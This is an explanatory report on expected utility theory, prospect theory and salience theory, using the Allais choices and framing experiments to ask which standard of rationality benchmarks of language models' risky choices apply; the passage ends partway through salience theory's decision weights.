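# Prospect Theory and Salience Theory as Benchmarks of Rational Choice

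## What is a choice compared with when it is called irrational?

Prospect theory and salience theory describe how people choose between options whose results depend on chance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published salience theory in 2012. Both theories start from the observation that people's choices differ in regular ways from those of someone who follows expected utility theory, which economists and philosophers usually take as the standard of rational choice under risk. This report uses "departure" to mean a pattern of choices that no one who maximises expected utility could show, whether or not the pattern is a mistake.

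Researchers have since turned the departures into tests. They ask people or AI language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in words) the original questions or similar ones, and describe the answers as rational, biased or human-like. The meaning of those words depends on the standard of comparison, and researchers use more than one.

### Expected value and expected utility

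A lottery is an option that yields stated payoffs with stated probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky call it a prospect. Here are two, which will serve for most of this section:

- A: 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66, nothing with probability 0.01
- B: 2,400 for sure

The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For A that is 0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 = 2,409, and for B it is 2,400. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected value, chooses A.

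Many sensible people would take B. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli gave a reason, which is that an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a rich man can reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper cannot. The prizes are the same, so the difference must be in what the money is worth to each man.

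Expected utility builds this in by replacing each payoff *x* with its utility to the chooser, *u*(*x*), before taking the sum:

EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *pₙu*(*xₙ*)

Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the payoff. Then *u*(2,500) = 50, *u*(2,400) ≈ 48.99 and *u*(0) = 0. Lottery A has an expected utility of 0.33 × 50 + 0.66 × 48.99 ≈ 48.83, and B has 48.99, so this person chooses B. Their certainty equivalent for A, the sure amount they would find as good as A, is 48.83 squared, or about 2,385. This is less than A's expected value of 2,409, so they are risk averse, and they still maximise expected utility. Any utility function that gets flatter as payoffs grow produces risk aversion.

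Expected utility theory can account for only some kinds of caution. Strictly, the theory assigns utility to everything the chooser owns after the draw, but the calculation above assumes they own nothing except their winnings. If the same person had savings of 3,000, they would switch to A, because the difference between 5,400 and 5,500 lies on a straighter stretch of the utility curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) summarises a related theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin presented in 2000. An expected-utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. So one cautious choice is no evidence against expected utility, but consistent caution over small sums is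 hard to reconcile with it.

### The axioms

Why should anyone maximise expected utility? The usual argument comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 started from preferences alone, with no utilities in sight. Write *L* ≿ *M* for "the chooser finds *L* at least as good as *M*", *L* ~ *M* for "equally good", and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* for a lottery that gives *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise. Their axioms, in a standard modern version, are these:

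| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The chooser can rank any two lotteries | *L* ≿ *M* or *M* ≿ *L* |
| Transitivity | Whoever finds *L* at least as good as *M*, and *M* as *N*, finds *L* at least as good as *N* | If *L* ≿ *M* and *M* ≿ *N*, then *L* ≿ *N* |
| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between | If *L* ≿ *M* ≿ *N*, then *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ~ *M* for some *p* from 0 to 1 |
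| Independence | A component common to two lotteries does not affect the choice between them | *L* ≿ *M* exactly when *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≿ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*, for every *N* and every *p* above 0 |

The theorem is that a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The chooser does not have to calculate anything, and the theorem does not restrict what they may want.

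Transitivity is defended by the money pump argument. Someone who likes *B* at least as much as *A*, *C* at least as much as *B*, and yet *A* strictly more than *C* will trade *A* for *B*, then *B* for *C*, and then pay to get *A* back. Continuity can be defended even when one of the outcomes is death. Many people say they would not accept any chance of dying for $10, however small, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. The main argument for independence is that only one outcome will happen, so whatever two options share in some eventuality gives no reason to choose one over the other.

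The theorem proves that obeying the axioms is equivalent to maximising expected utility, but it provides none of these arguments. The claim that a rational person must obey the axioms is a separate premise, which philosophers dispute.

Two further rules, dominance and invariance, usually go unstated. Dominance requires preferring an option that gives a better chance of reaching every payoff level. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less obeys it automatically. Invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. Anyone who writes a lottery as a list of payoffs and probabilities already assumes invariance, because they treat nothing else about its presentation as relevant. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) ranked independence, which they call cancellation, as the easiest rule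 to reject, followed by transitivity, with dominance and invariance the hardest.

People also violate the top two requirements, invariance and dominance. In a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman describe, 18 percent of respondents favoured radiation over surgery when the statistics counted survivors, and 44 percent did when the same statistics counted deaths. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients. In another problem, 150 people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 percent. Combined, they give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss, which 3 percent chose, give a 25 percent chance of winning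 $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When the experimenters presented the options already combined, everyone chose the better one.

### The Allais pair

Independence is the axiom that expected utility cannot do without, and its best-known counterexample comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953 with very large prizes. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, used a version with moderate ones. Its first question is the choice between A and B above. The second is between:

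- C: 2,500 with probability 0.33, otherwise nothing
- D: 2,400 with probability 0.34, otherwise nothing

The subjects were students and university faculty, 72 of them for the first question. The money was imaginary, in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. In the first choice 82 percent preferred B, the sure 2,400. In the second 83 percent preferred C, with its slightly smaller chance of a slightly larger prize. Kahneman and Tversky report that 61 percent gave both of these answers. (That figure is a little too low to fit the other two. If the same people answered both questions, at least 65 percent must have chosen B and C, so either the groups differed somewhat or one of the numbers is off. It is a majority regardless.)

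No utility function fits B together with C. Someone who strictly prefers B to A must have

*u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.66*u*(2,400) + 0.01*u*(0)

and taking 0.66*u*(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34*u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.01*u*(0).

Someone who strictly prefers C to D must have

0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.67*u*(0) > 0.34*u*(2,400) + 0.66*u*(0)

and taking 0.66*u*(0) from both sides leaves

0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.34*u*(2,400).

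The second result is the first with its sign reversed. The chooser's risk aversion and wealth make no difference, because the algebra doesn't depend on the shape of *u*. For instance, the chooser with square-root utility prefers B to A by 0.157 units of utility and D to C by the same amount.

A table of numbered tickets shows where independence comes in. One ticket out of 100 wins:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
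| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options. Without that column, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who obeys independence chooses either A and C or B and D. Most of the subjects evidently cared what was in the last column, which made one of the options certain when it held 2,400. Prospect theory and salience theory explain these subjects' choices differently, and some philosophers defend the choices as reasonable.

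### Three yardsticks

There are four ways to answer the two questions, and they score differently depending on what the tester is looking for.

| Answers | Some utility function fits | Highest expected value in both choices | Majority answer in both choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B and D | Yes | No | No |
| B and C | No | No | Yes |
| A and D | No | No | No |

The second column covers consistency with the axioms. *STEER* (2024), a set of tests for the economic rationality of language models, takes this approach, with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as the ideal. So does *Utility Engineering* (2025), which checks whether a model's preferences are complete and transitive and how well a single utility function predicts them. A risk-averse chooser can satisfy the axioms. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) makes this explicit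 by assuming only that a rational agent maximises the expectation of some increasing function of wealth. It infers that function from each model's decisions and uses it to measure the model's risk aversion, which it treats as a preference rather than a failure of rationality.

Maximising expected value is only one of the many policies that the axioms allow, and it fails badly as a general rule of rationality. In the St. Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay their savings to play. The square-root chooser, again with no other wealth, values the game at about $5.83. Tversky and Kahneman note that a chooser who maximises expected value will always respect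 dominance and invariance. When the stakes are small relative to the chooser's wealth, maximising expected value also leads to nearly the same choices as maximising expected utility.

Maximizing expected gains is easily confused with obeying expected utility theory (EUT). *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the four axioms and, separately, on choices between a sure sum and a gamble. It reports that models which reason at length before answering default to "maximizing expected gains as prescribed by EUT". But EUT prescribes this only for a chooser whose utility increases linearly with money. A model that chose like the square-root chooser would obey the theory just as fully but would appear to fall short on the second test.

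The last column of the table is about human-likeness, meaning how closely a chooser's decisions match those of people, rational or not. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) uses this standard, as do Tak and colleagues when they ask whether a model told to feel fear becomes more cautious, as frightened people do. Human-likeness can conflict with consistency, since the most common human answers to the Allais pair break an axiom. People also differ from one another. About 18 percent of the 1979 subjects chose A, so a model that always answered B and C would match the majority but be far more uniform than any group of people. A model can also give a human-looking answer without reaching it the way a person would. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) makes this distinction with the St. Petersburg game, in which a model may offer a modest,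 human-sounding sum to play. The experimenters alter the game to test whether the model's offers stay coherent.

Prospect theory and salience theory belong with this last yardstick, because their inventors built them to describe how people choose. Kahneman and Tversky criticised expected utility as a description of behaviour and proposed prospect theory as a better one. *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2012) likewise gives an account of observed behaviour, including the Allais choices. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no theory could be both an adequate guide to rational choice and an accurate account of actual choice. Their reason was that people violate dominance and invariance, which no acceptable guide could permit.

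When a chooser's answers fit prospect theory, the fit itself shows that they resemble the answers people give. We can call this resemblance a fault if we have an argument that departing from expected utility theory is a mistake for this chooser in particular, or a merit if it serves some purpose, such as predicting what people will do. Neither prospect theory nor salience theory contains an argument for either judgment.

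## How does prospect theory explain choices that expected utility cannot?

Like expected utility theory, prospect theory multiplies each outcome's value by a weight and adds up the results, but it defines both the value and the weight differently. An outcome's value depends on how far it lies above or below a reference point, and its weight is a distorted version of its probability. In prospect theory, the chooser also simplifies the options before evaluating them, a step that expected utility theory lacks.

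Kahneman and Tversky identified three tenets in the view they criticized. Expectation means that the chooser weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and sums the results. Asset integration means that the chooser adds each payoff to what they already own and judges the total. Risk aversion means that the utility function is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms imply only the first tenet. Economists usually add the other two, so a choice can conflict with ordinary economic practice without violating any axiom.

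### Editing the options

In the 1979 version the chooser first edits the lotteries, using some or all of these operations:

| Operation | What the chooser does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Treats payoffs as gains or losses | A tax bill counts as a loss, not as a smaller fortune |
| Combination | Merges identical payoffs | Two separate 25% chances of 200 become a 50% chance of 200 |
| Segregation | Splits off the part that is certain | An 80% chance of 300, otherwise 200, becomes a sure 200 plus an 80% chance of 100 more |
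| Cancellation | Drops whatever the options share | A bonus that comes with either option is ignored |
| Simplification | Rounds, and discards very unlikely outcomes | A 49% chance of 101 becomes an even chance of 100 |
| Detecting dominance | Rejects an option that is visibly worse | |

Kahneman and Tversky illustrated cancellation with three choice problems. Of 95 people, 80 percent preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When both probabilities were divided by four, 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Like the Allais pair, these preferences violate the independence axiom. The third problem was a two-stage game. Players had a 75 percent chance of leaving the first stage with nothing and a 25 percent chance of reaching the second, where they would receive either a sure 3,000 or an 80 percent chance of 4,000. They had to choose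 between these before the game started. The overall chances were again 25 percent for 3,000 and 20 percent for 4,000, but now 78 percent of 141 people chose the 3,000. They apparently ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options.

The independence axiom implies that a first stage shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them. People ignore that stage when they see it separately, but not when the experimenter has already multiplied its probability into those of the final outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser may choose either gamble but must make the same choice in both versions.

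Editing is the least exact part of prospect theory. Its result can depend on the order of the operations, which Kahneman and Tversky did not specify. They analyzed only problems where they thought the edited form was clear.

### The reference point

Coding outcomes as gains or losses requires a reference point. Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000 and could now have either another 500 for sure or an even chance of another 1,000. Of these, 84 percent chose the sure 500. They asked 68 others to imagine receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69 percent chose the gamble. Yet both groups faced the same choice between ending up 1,500 richer for certain and having an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer.

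The axioms of expected utility theory do not forbid this reference dependence, because they leave open what an outcome is. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz had already proposed a utility function for gains and losses that kept the expectation rule. Asset integration, the assumption that utility belongs to total wealth, does forbid it, because utility then cannot depend on how the person arrived at the total. Anyone who prefers the sure option in one problem must therefore prefer it in the other. A defender could satisfy the axioms by counting losing 500 and failing to gain 500 as different outcomes, but this would violate invariance by treating two descriptions of the same money as different options.

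The reference point is usually what the chooser has now, though it can be what they expected to have. Someone who has lost 2,000 and has not accepted the loss may see a sure gain of 1,000 as a remaining loss of 1,000, and gamble to break even. Kahneman and Tversky cite the observation that people bet more on long shots later in a day at the races. They had no formula for the reference point, so researchers have to infer it from the situation or assume it.

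### The value function

The value function *v* gives the worth of each gain or loss. It has two main features besides its zero point.

Prospect theory assumes diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses. The difference between gaining 100 and 200 seems larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and 1,200, and the same goes for losses. The value function *v* therefore flattens in both directions, which favours caution with gains and gambling with losses. To test this, Kahneman and Tversky offered 68 people either a 25 percent chance of 6,000 or a lottery with a 25 percent chance of 4,000 and a 25 percent chance of 2,000. The second option was chosen by 82 percent. When the gains were replaced with losses, 70 percent of 64 people preferred the single large loss. Every probability is 25 percent, so the decision weights cancel out, and these majority preferences imply that *v*(6,000) is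 less than *v*(4,000) + *v*(2,000), while *v*(−6,000) is greater than *v*(−4,000) + *v*(−2,000).

Expected utility theory allows a curve with this shape at a single level of wealth. The flattening for gains is ordinary risk aversion. The flattening for losses produces risk seeking, which conflicts only with the economists' third tenet, risk aversion. But asset integration requires the bend in the curve to stay at a fixed level of wealth, while in prospect theory it moves with the reference point.

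The other feature is loss aversion, which means that the curve is steeper for losses than for gains. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked how large a possible gain would have to be to make up for an equally likely loss. The median answers were $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150. Psychologists and economists have since disputed how general this asymmetry is. Expected utility can explain the refusal of one favourable bet, because a utility function for wealth may also have a kink, with a steeper slope below it than above. But it cannot accommodate a kink that moves with the chooser to every level of wealth. Rabin's theorem shows that an expected-utility maximiser who refused small favourable bets at every level of wealth would also have to refuse some extremely favourable large ones.

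The 1992 paper gives the value function a formula, with median estimates for its subjects:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

The exponent is less than 1, which produces diminishing sensitivity, and the coefficient of 2.25 represents loss aversion. A gain of $100 has a value of about 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129.5.

### Decision weights

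The remaining component is probability weighting. Of 72 people in the 1979 study, 72 percent preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, the lottery's expected value. When the amounts were losses, 83 percent preferred the sure loss of 5. Diminishing sensitivity alone would lead to the opposite choices, so people must give small probabilities more weight than their stated values. The questions stated the probabilities, so the subjects did not misjudge them. A decision weight measures how much a probability affects the choice, and someone can know that a coin is fair and still give heads a weight below one half.

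People also respond strongly to the step from near-certainty to certainty. Kahneman and Tversky use an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, though each removal lowers the probability of death by 1/6. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call this tendency to overweight both sure things and improbable events the psychophysics of chance.

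Certainty makes gains more attractive and losses more unpleasant, which a simple dislike of variation cannot explain. When offered a sure loss of 3,000 or an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, 92 percent of respondents chose the gamble. The sure loss has no variation and is smaller on average (3,000 against 3,200), so anyone who preferred a higher average and less variation would have chosen it.

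Insurance provides a less obvious case. Suppose a full policy is only just worth its premium. The insurer now offers a policy at half the premium, with a catch. If damage occurs, there is an even chance that the customer pays the other half and receives full cover, and an even chance that the insurer returns the payment and covers nothing. Of 95 Stanford students, 80 percent refused the offer. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would accept it. Let *p* be the probability of damage, and set the utility of present wealth at 1 and that of suffering the whole loss at 0. The full policy is exactly as good as no insurance, so paying the full premium leaves a utility of 1 − *p*. Because the utility curve flattens, paying half the premium leaves more than 1 − *p*/2. The new policy is therefore worth more than

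(1 − *p*)(1 − *p*/2) + (*p*/2)(1 − *p*) + (*p*/2) × 0 = 1 − *p*,

which is the value of the full policy. In prospect theory the refusal makes sense, because reducing a small risk by half removes less than half of its weight.

Probability weighting is the only one of prospect theory's four components that the axioms of expected utility rule out by themselves. Under the independence axiom, moving a 1% chance from a worse payoff to a better one must be worth the same whatever happens in the other 99% of cases. Each payoff's utility must therefore be weighted by its actual probability, and no choice of reference point or utility function can accommodate a different weight.

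### From separate to cumulative weights

The 1979 theory applies a weighting function π to each probability separately. A lottery that gives *x* with probability *p*, *y* with probability *q* and otherwise nothing is worth π(*p*)*v*(*x*) + π(*q*)*v*(*y*). (If every payoff is a gain, or every payoff a loss, the chooser counts the smallest one as certain and weights only the difference.) The Allais choices then imply something about π. Whoever takes the sure 2,400 must have

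*v*(2,400) > π(0.66)*v*(2,400) + π(0.33)*v*(2,500),

and whoever then takes the 33 percent chance of 2,500 over the 34 percent chance of 2,400 must have

π(0.33)*v*(2,500) > π(0.34)*v*(2,400).

Together these give 1 − π(0.66) > π(0.34), so the decision weights for the probabilities 0.66 and 0.34 add up to less than 1. Kahneman and Tversky called this property subcertainty.

Weighting each probability separately can rank a worse lottery above a better one. If a 1 percent chance has a weight of 0.055 and a 2 percent chance has a weight of 0.081, two separate 1 percent chances have a total weight of 0.110. A lottery with a 1 percent chance of 100 and another 1 percent chance of 99 would then be valued above the plainly better option of a 2 percent chance of 100. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky relied on an editing step to remove such options before the chooser evaluated them. Separate weights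 also did not extend easily to lotteries with many payoffs.

The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, solves both problems with a method that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. The chooser ranks the gains from best to worst. Each gain's weight is the weight of the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight of the chance of doing better. In the example, the payoff of 100 gets 0.055 and the payoff of 99 gets only the remaining 0.026, so splitting a prize no longer creates extra weight. For losses, the chooser starts from the worst and works up.

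The weighting function is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A γ of 1 would leave probabilities as they are.

| Stated probability | Weight for gains | Weight for losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 0.95 | 0.793 | 0.850 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.945 |

The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who were each paid $25 to attend three one-hour sessions. A computer showed them a lottery and seven sure sums, and they said which sums they preferred to the lottery. They then did the same with seven new sums, spaced more closely, to narrow down the certainty equivalent. The main part of the study used 56 lotteries, half with gains and half with losses. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each person separately and published the medians.

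They illustrate the method with a die. If it shows an even number, the player wins that many dollars, and if it shows an odd number, the player pays that many. With the published estimates, the weights are:

| Payoff | Probability | Calculation | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 | 0.167 | *w*(1/6) | 0.239 |
| $4 | 0.167 | *w*(2/6) − *w*(1/6) | 0.097 |
| $2 | 0.167 | *w*(3/6) − *w*(2/6) | 0.085 |
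| −$1 | 0.167 | *w*(3/6) − *w*(2/6) | 0.105 |
| −$3 | 0.167 | *w*(2/6) − *w*(1/6) | 0.119 |
| −$5 | 0.167 | *w*(1/6) | 0.231 |

The most extreme payoffs get the most weight. The gains add 1.64 to the game's value and the losses subtract 3.08, so the player refuses, although the game pays 50 cents on average. Without loss aversion, the losses would subtract only 1.37 and the player would accept.

The median estimates of prospect theory's parameters, taken together, do not necessarily describe any one person. The published medians imply that a person would accept a 50-50 bet that could lose $100 only if it could also win about $274, but the median subject asked for $202.

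### The Allais pair in numbers

The lotteries are A (2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66, otherwise nothing), B (2,400 for sure), C (2,500 with probability 0.33) and D (2,400 with probability 0.34). All the payoffs are gains, so loss aversion has no effect. If we set the value of 2,400 to 1, the value of 2,500 is (2,500/2,400)^0.88 ≈ 1.0366. The weights needed are *w*(0.33) ≈ 0.3342, *w*(0.34) ≈ 0.3394 and *w*(0.99) ≈ 0.9116.

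In A, the best payoff gets the weight *w*(0.33), and 2,400 gets *w*(0.99) − *w*(0.33) ≈ 0.5774:

A = 0.3342 × 1.0366 + 0.5774 × 1 ≈ 0.924

B = 1

C = 0.3342 × 1.0366 ≈ 0.346

D = 0.3394 × 1 ≈ 0.339

The chooser takes B and then C, as most of the 1979 subjects did. The chooser strongly prefers B to A, because a 1 percent risk of getting nothing lowers A's certainty equivalent to about 2,190, more than 200 below its expected value. The preference for C over D is narrow.

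Probability weighting alone produces the reversal. Without it, the value function gives 1.002 for A and 1 for B, and 0.342 for C and 0.340 for D, so the chooser takes A and C, which is consistent with independence. With these weights, the square-root chooser from the previous section, who preferred B and D, switches to B and C. In both choices, the cautious option raises the probability of winning something by 0.01. Going from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.088 to the weight, while going from 0.33 to 0.34 adds 0.005, about a seventeenth as much.

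Tversky and Kahneman found that the weighting formula fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, which excludes 0.99. However, the result does not depend on the exact weight of 0.99, because B beats A as long as that weight is below about 0.988.

### Four attitudes to risk

The two curves together predict that people will be neither generally cautious nor generally bold. This is the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, shown here by the 1992 subjects' median certainty equivalents and by what the formulas give:

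| Lottery | Expected value | Median answer | Formulas | Attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 | Risk seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 | Risk averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Risk averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | Risk seeking |

Overweighting small probabilities makes both lottery tickets and insurance attractive. At high probabilities, underweighting and the curvature of the value function together produce risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses. Of the 25 subjects, 22 showed all four tendencies. The subjects sought risk in 78 percent of choices about unlikely gains, but in only 10 percent of choices about gains with a probability of one half or more.

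The subjects' pay did not depend on their answers. As evidence from high stakes, Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their monthly income in one session. On average, they still valued a 5 percent chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But they showed little risk aversion for likely gains, so the experiment supports only part of the pattern.

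An unusual utility function could produce the same answers for any single prize, since a curve that bends the right way will fit a list of certainty equivalents for $100, but it fails once the prize changes. Suppose someone gives the median answers, and let the utility of winning nothing be 0 and of winning $100 be 1. This person values a 5 percent chance of $100 at $14, so $14 has a utility of 0.05. They value an even chance of $100 at $36, so $36 has a utility of 0.5 and $50 has more than that. But they value a 10 percent chance of $50 at $9, so $9 has a utility of more than 0.05. Expected utility therefore implies that they prefer $9 to $14.

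### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) showed that wording alone can move the reference point. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, and that programme B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. Another group of 155 read the same story, but were told that 400 people would die under programme C, and that programme D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would.

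| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half the people would choose differently depending on the wording.

According to prospect theory, the first wording sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so survivors count as gains, and the second sets it at no deaths, so deaths count as losses. The published estimates of the theory's parameters come from choices about dollars, but applying them to lives illustrates the explanation. When the outcomes are gains, the gamble is worth 0.88 times as much as saving 200 people for certain, so the certain programme is better. When they are losses, the gamble is 0.81 times as bad as 400 certain deaths, so the gamble is better. No utility function for the number of survivors can produce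 this switch, because the number of survivors is the same under both wordings.

### The authors' view of rationality

Kahneman and Tversky meant prospect theory to describe choices, not to recommend them. In 1979 they wrote that it must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", among them inconsistent and intransitive preferences. They expected people to correct these when they noticed them, but thought they persisted because people often have no chance to notice. The disease problem suggests that noticing is not always enough. In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman report showing both versions to the same respondents and discussing the conflict with them. Many still wanted to avoid risk in the version about lives saved and take risks in the version about lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a visual illusion, which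 does not go away when the viewer learns the truth.

In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman also disagreed with economists who had responded to Allais by weakening the theory of rational choice. If people violate independence, one can drop the axiom and hope that the remaining theory both describes how people choose and prescribes how they should. But people also violate invariance and dominance, which no one would give up as rules of rationality, so Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no theory can do both.

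They were also unwilling to dismiss independence as a mere convention. They gave 72 physicians a choice of treatments for a tumour, and 65 percent preferred a certain 18 years of life to an 80 percent chance of 30 years. When the chances of survival were a quarter as large, 68 percent preferred the longer but less likely survival. A third version had the same overall chances as the second but split them into two steps, with a 25 percent chance that the tumour was treatable, followed by the original choice. In this version 68 percent preferred the 18 years, including 56 percent of those who had just chosen the opposite in the second. So people follow independence when they can easily see how it applies. A theorist who drops the axiom to make the Allais choices rational has to explain why the same people obey it when the problem is laid out in steps.

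The cumulative theory of 1992 obeys dominance, so it cannot explain some of the violations that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1986. They still called it "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", and they rejected two common arguments for assuming that people are rational. The first is that competition eliminates irrational behaviour, but people can spend a lifetime in competitive markets without learning to ignore framing. The second is that a theory without rationality would be chaotic, but they argued that human choices are orderly even when they are not rational in the traditional sense. Although they rejected the rational model as an account of how people choose, they continued to use it as the standard for measuring biases. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman later described their work as a study of the biases that separate people's choices from the optimal choices assumed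 in models of rational agents.

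## How does salience theory explain the same choices by attention?

In salience theory, the value of a lottery depends partly on the alternative, whereas in prospect theory it is the same whatever else is on offer. The chooser, whom Bordalo and colleagues call a local thinker, notices where the two options differ most and gives those differences too much weight. A local thinker gambles when the prize stands out and plays safe when the risk of a poor result stands out.

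In the basic version of the theory, the local thinker counts payoffs as gains and losses from zero, as in prospect theory, but values each extra dollar equally instead of using a curved value function. Any departure from maximising expected value must therefore come from the decision weights.

### States of the world and their salience

A state of the world is one possible outcome of chance, described fully enough to determine what each option pays. Suppose one lottery pays 10 or 5 and another pays 7 or 9, each with equal chances. If a separate coin decides each lottery, there are four states, with payoffs of (10, 7), (10, 9), (5, 7) and (5, 9). If the same coin decides both, there are only two, for instance (10, 7) and (5, 9). Expected utility theory and prospect theory predict the same choice in both cases, because each lottery's payoffs and probabilities are the same, but salience theory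 can predict different choices.

The salience of a state is a number that measures how much its payoffs stand out. Bordalo and colleagues give this formula as an example:

σ(*x*, *y*) = |*x* − *y*| / (|*x*| + |*y*| + θ)

Here *x* and *y* are what the two lotteries pay in that state, and θ is a small positive number. Other formulas are possible, but each must have three properties:

- Ordering: widening the range between the two payoffs makes a state more salient.
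- Diminishing sensitivity: adding the same amount to two positive payoffs makes the state less salient.
- Reflection: if one pair of gains is more salient than another, it remains so when all the gains become losses.

With θ = 0.1 the formula gives these values:

| Payoffs in the state | Salience | Compared with the first row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 200 | 0.333 | |
| 0 and 200 | 0.9995 | Wider range |
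| 1,100 and 1,200 | 0.043 | Both payoffs higher by 1,000 |
| −100 and −200 | 0.333 | Losses instead of gains |

Diminishing sensitivity comes from the psychology of perception, where a given change in brightness is harder to see in a bright room than in a dim one. The constant θ matters mainly when a payoff is zero. Without it, any prize compared with a payoff of zero would have a salience of 1, so a cent would stand out as much as a million dollars.

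### From salience to decision weights

The local thinker ranks the states, with 1 for the most salient, and multiplies each state's probability by δ raised to the power of its rank. The parameter δ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1:

weight of state *s* = *p*ₛδ^*k*ₛ / (*p*₁δ^*k*₁ + *p*₂δ^*k*₂ + … + *pₙ*δ^*kₙ*)

where *p*ₛ is the state's probability and *k*ₛ its rank. With δ = 1 the weights equal the true probabilities, and the chooser maximises expected value. As δ approaches 0, only the most salient state counts.

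The division does not affect which of two lotteries the chooser takes. They take *L* over *M* if the sum of *p*ₛδ^*k*ₛ(*L*ₛ − *M*ₛ) over all states is positive, where *L*ₛ and *M*ₛ are the payoffs in state *s*.

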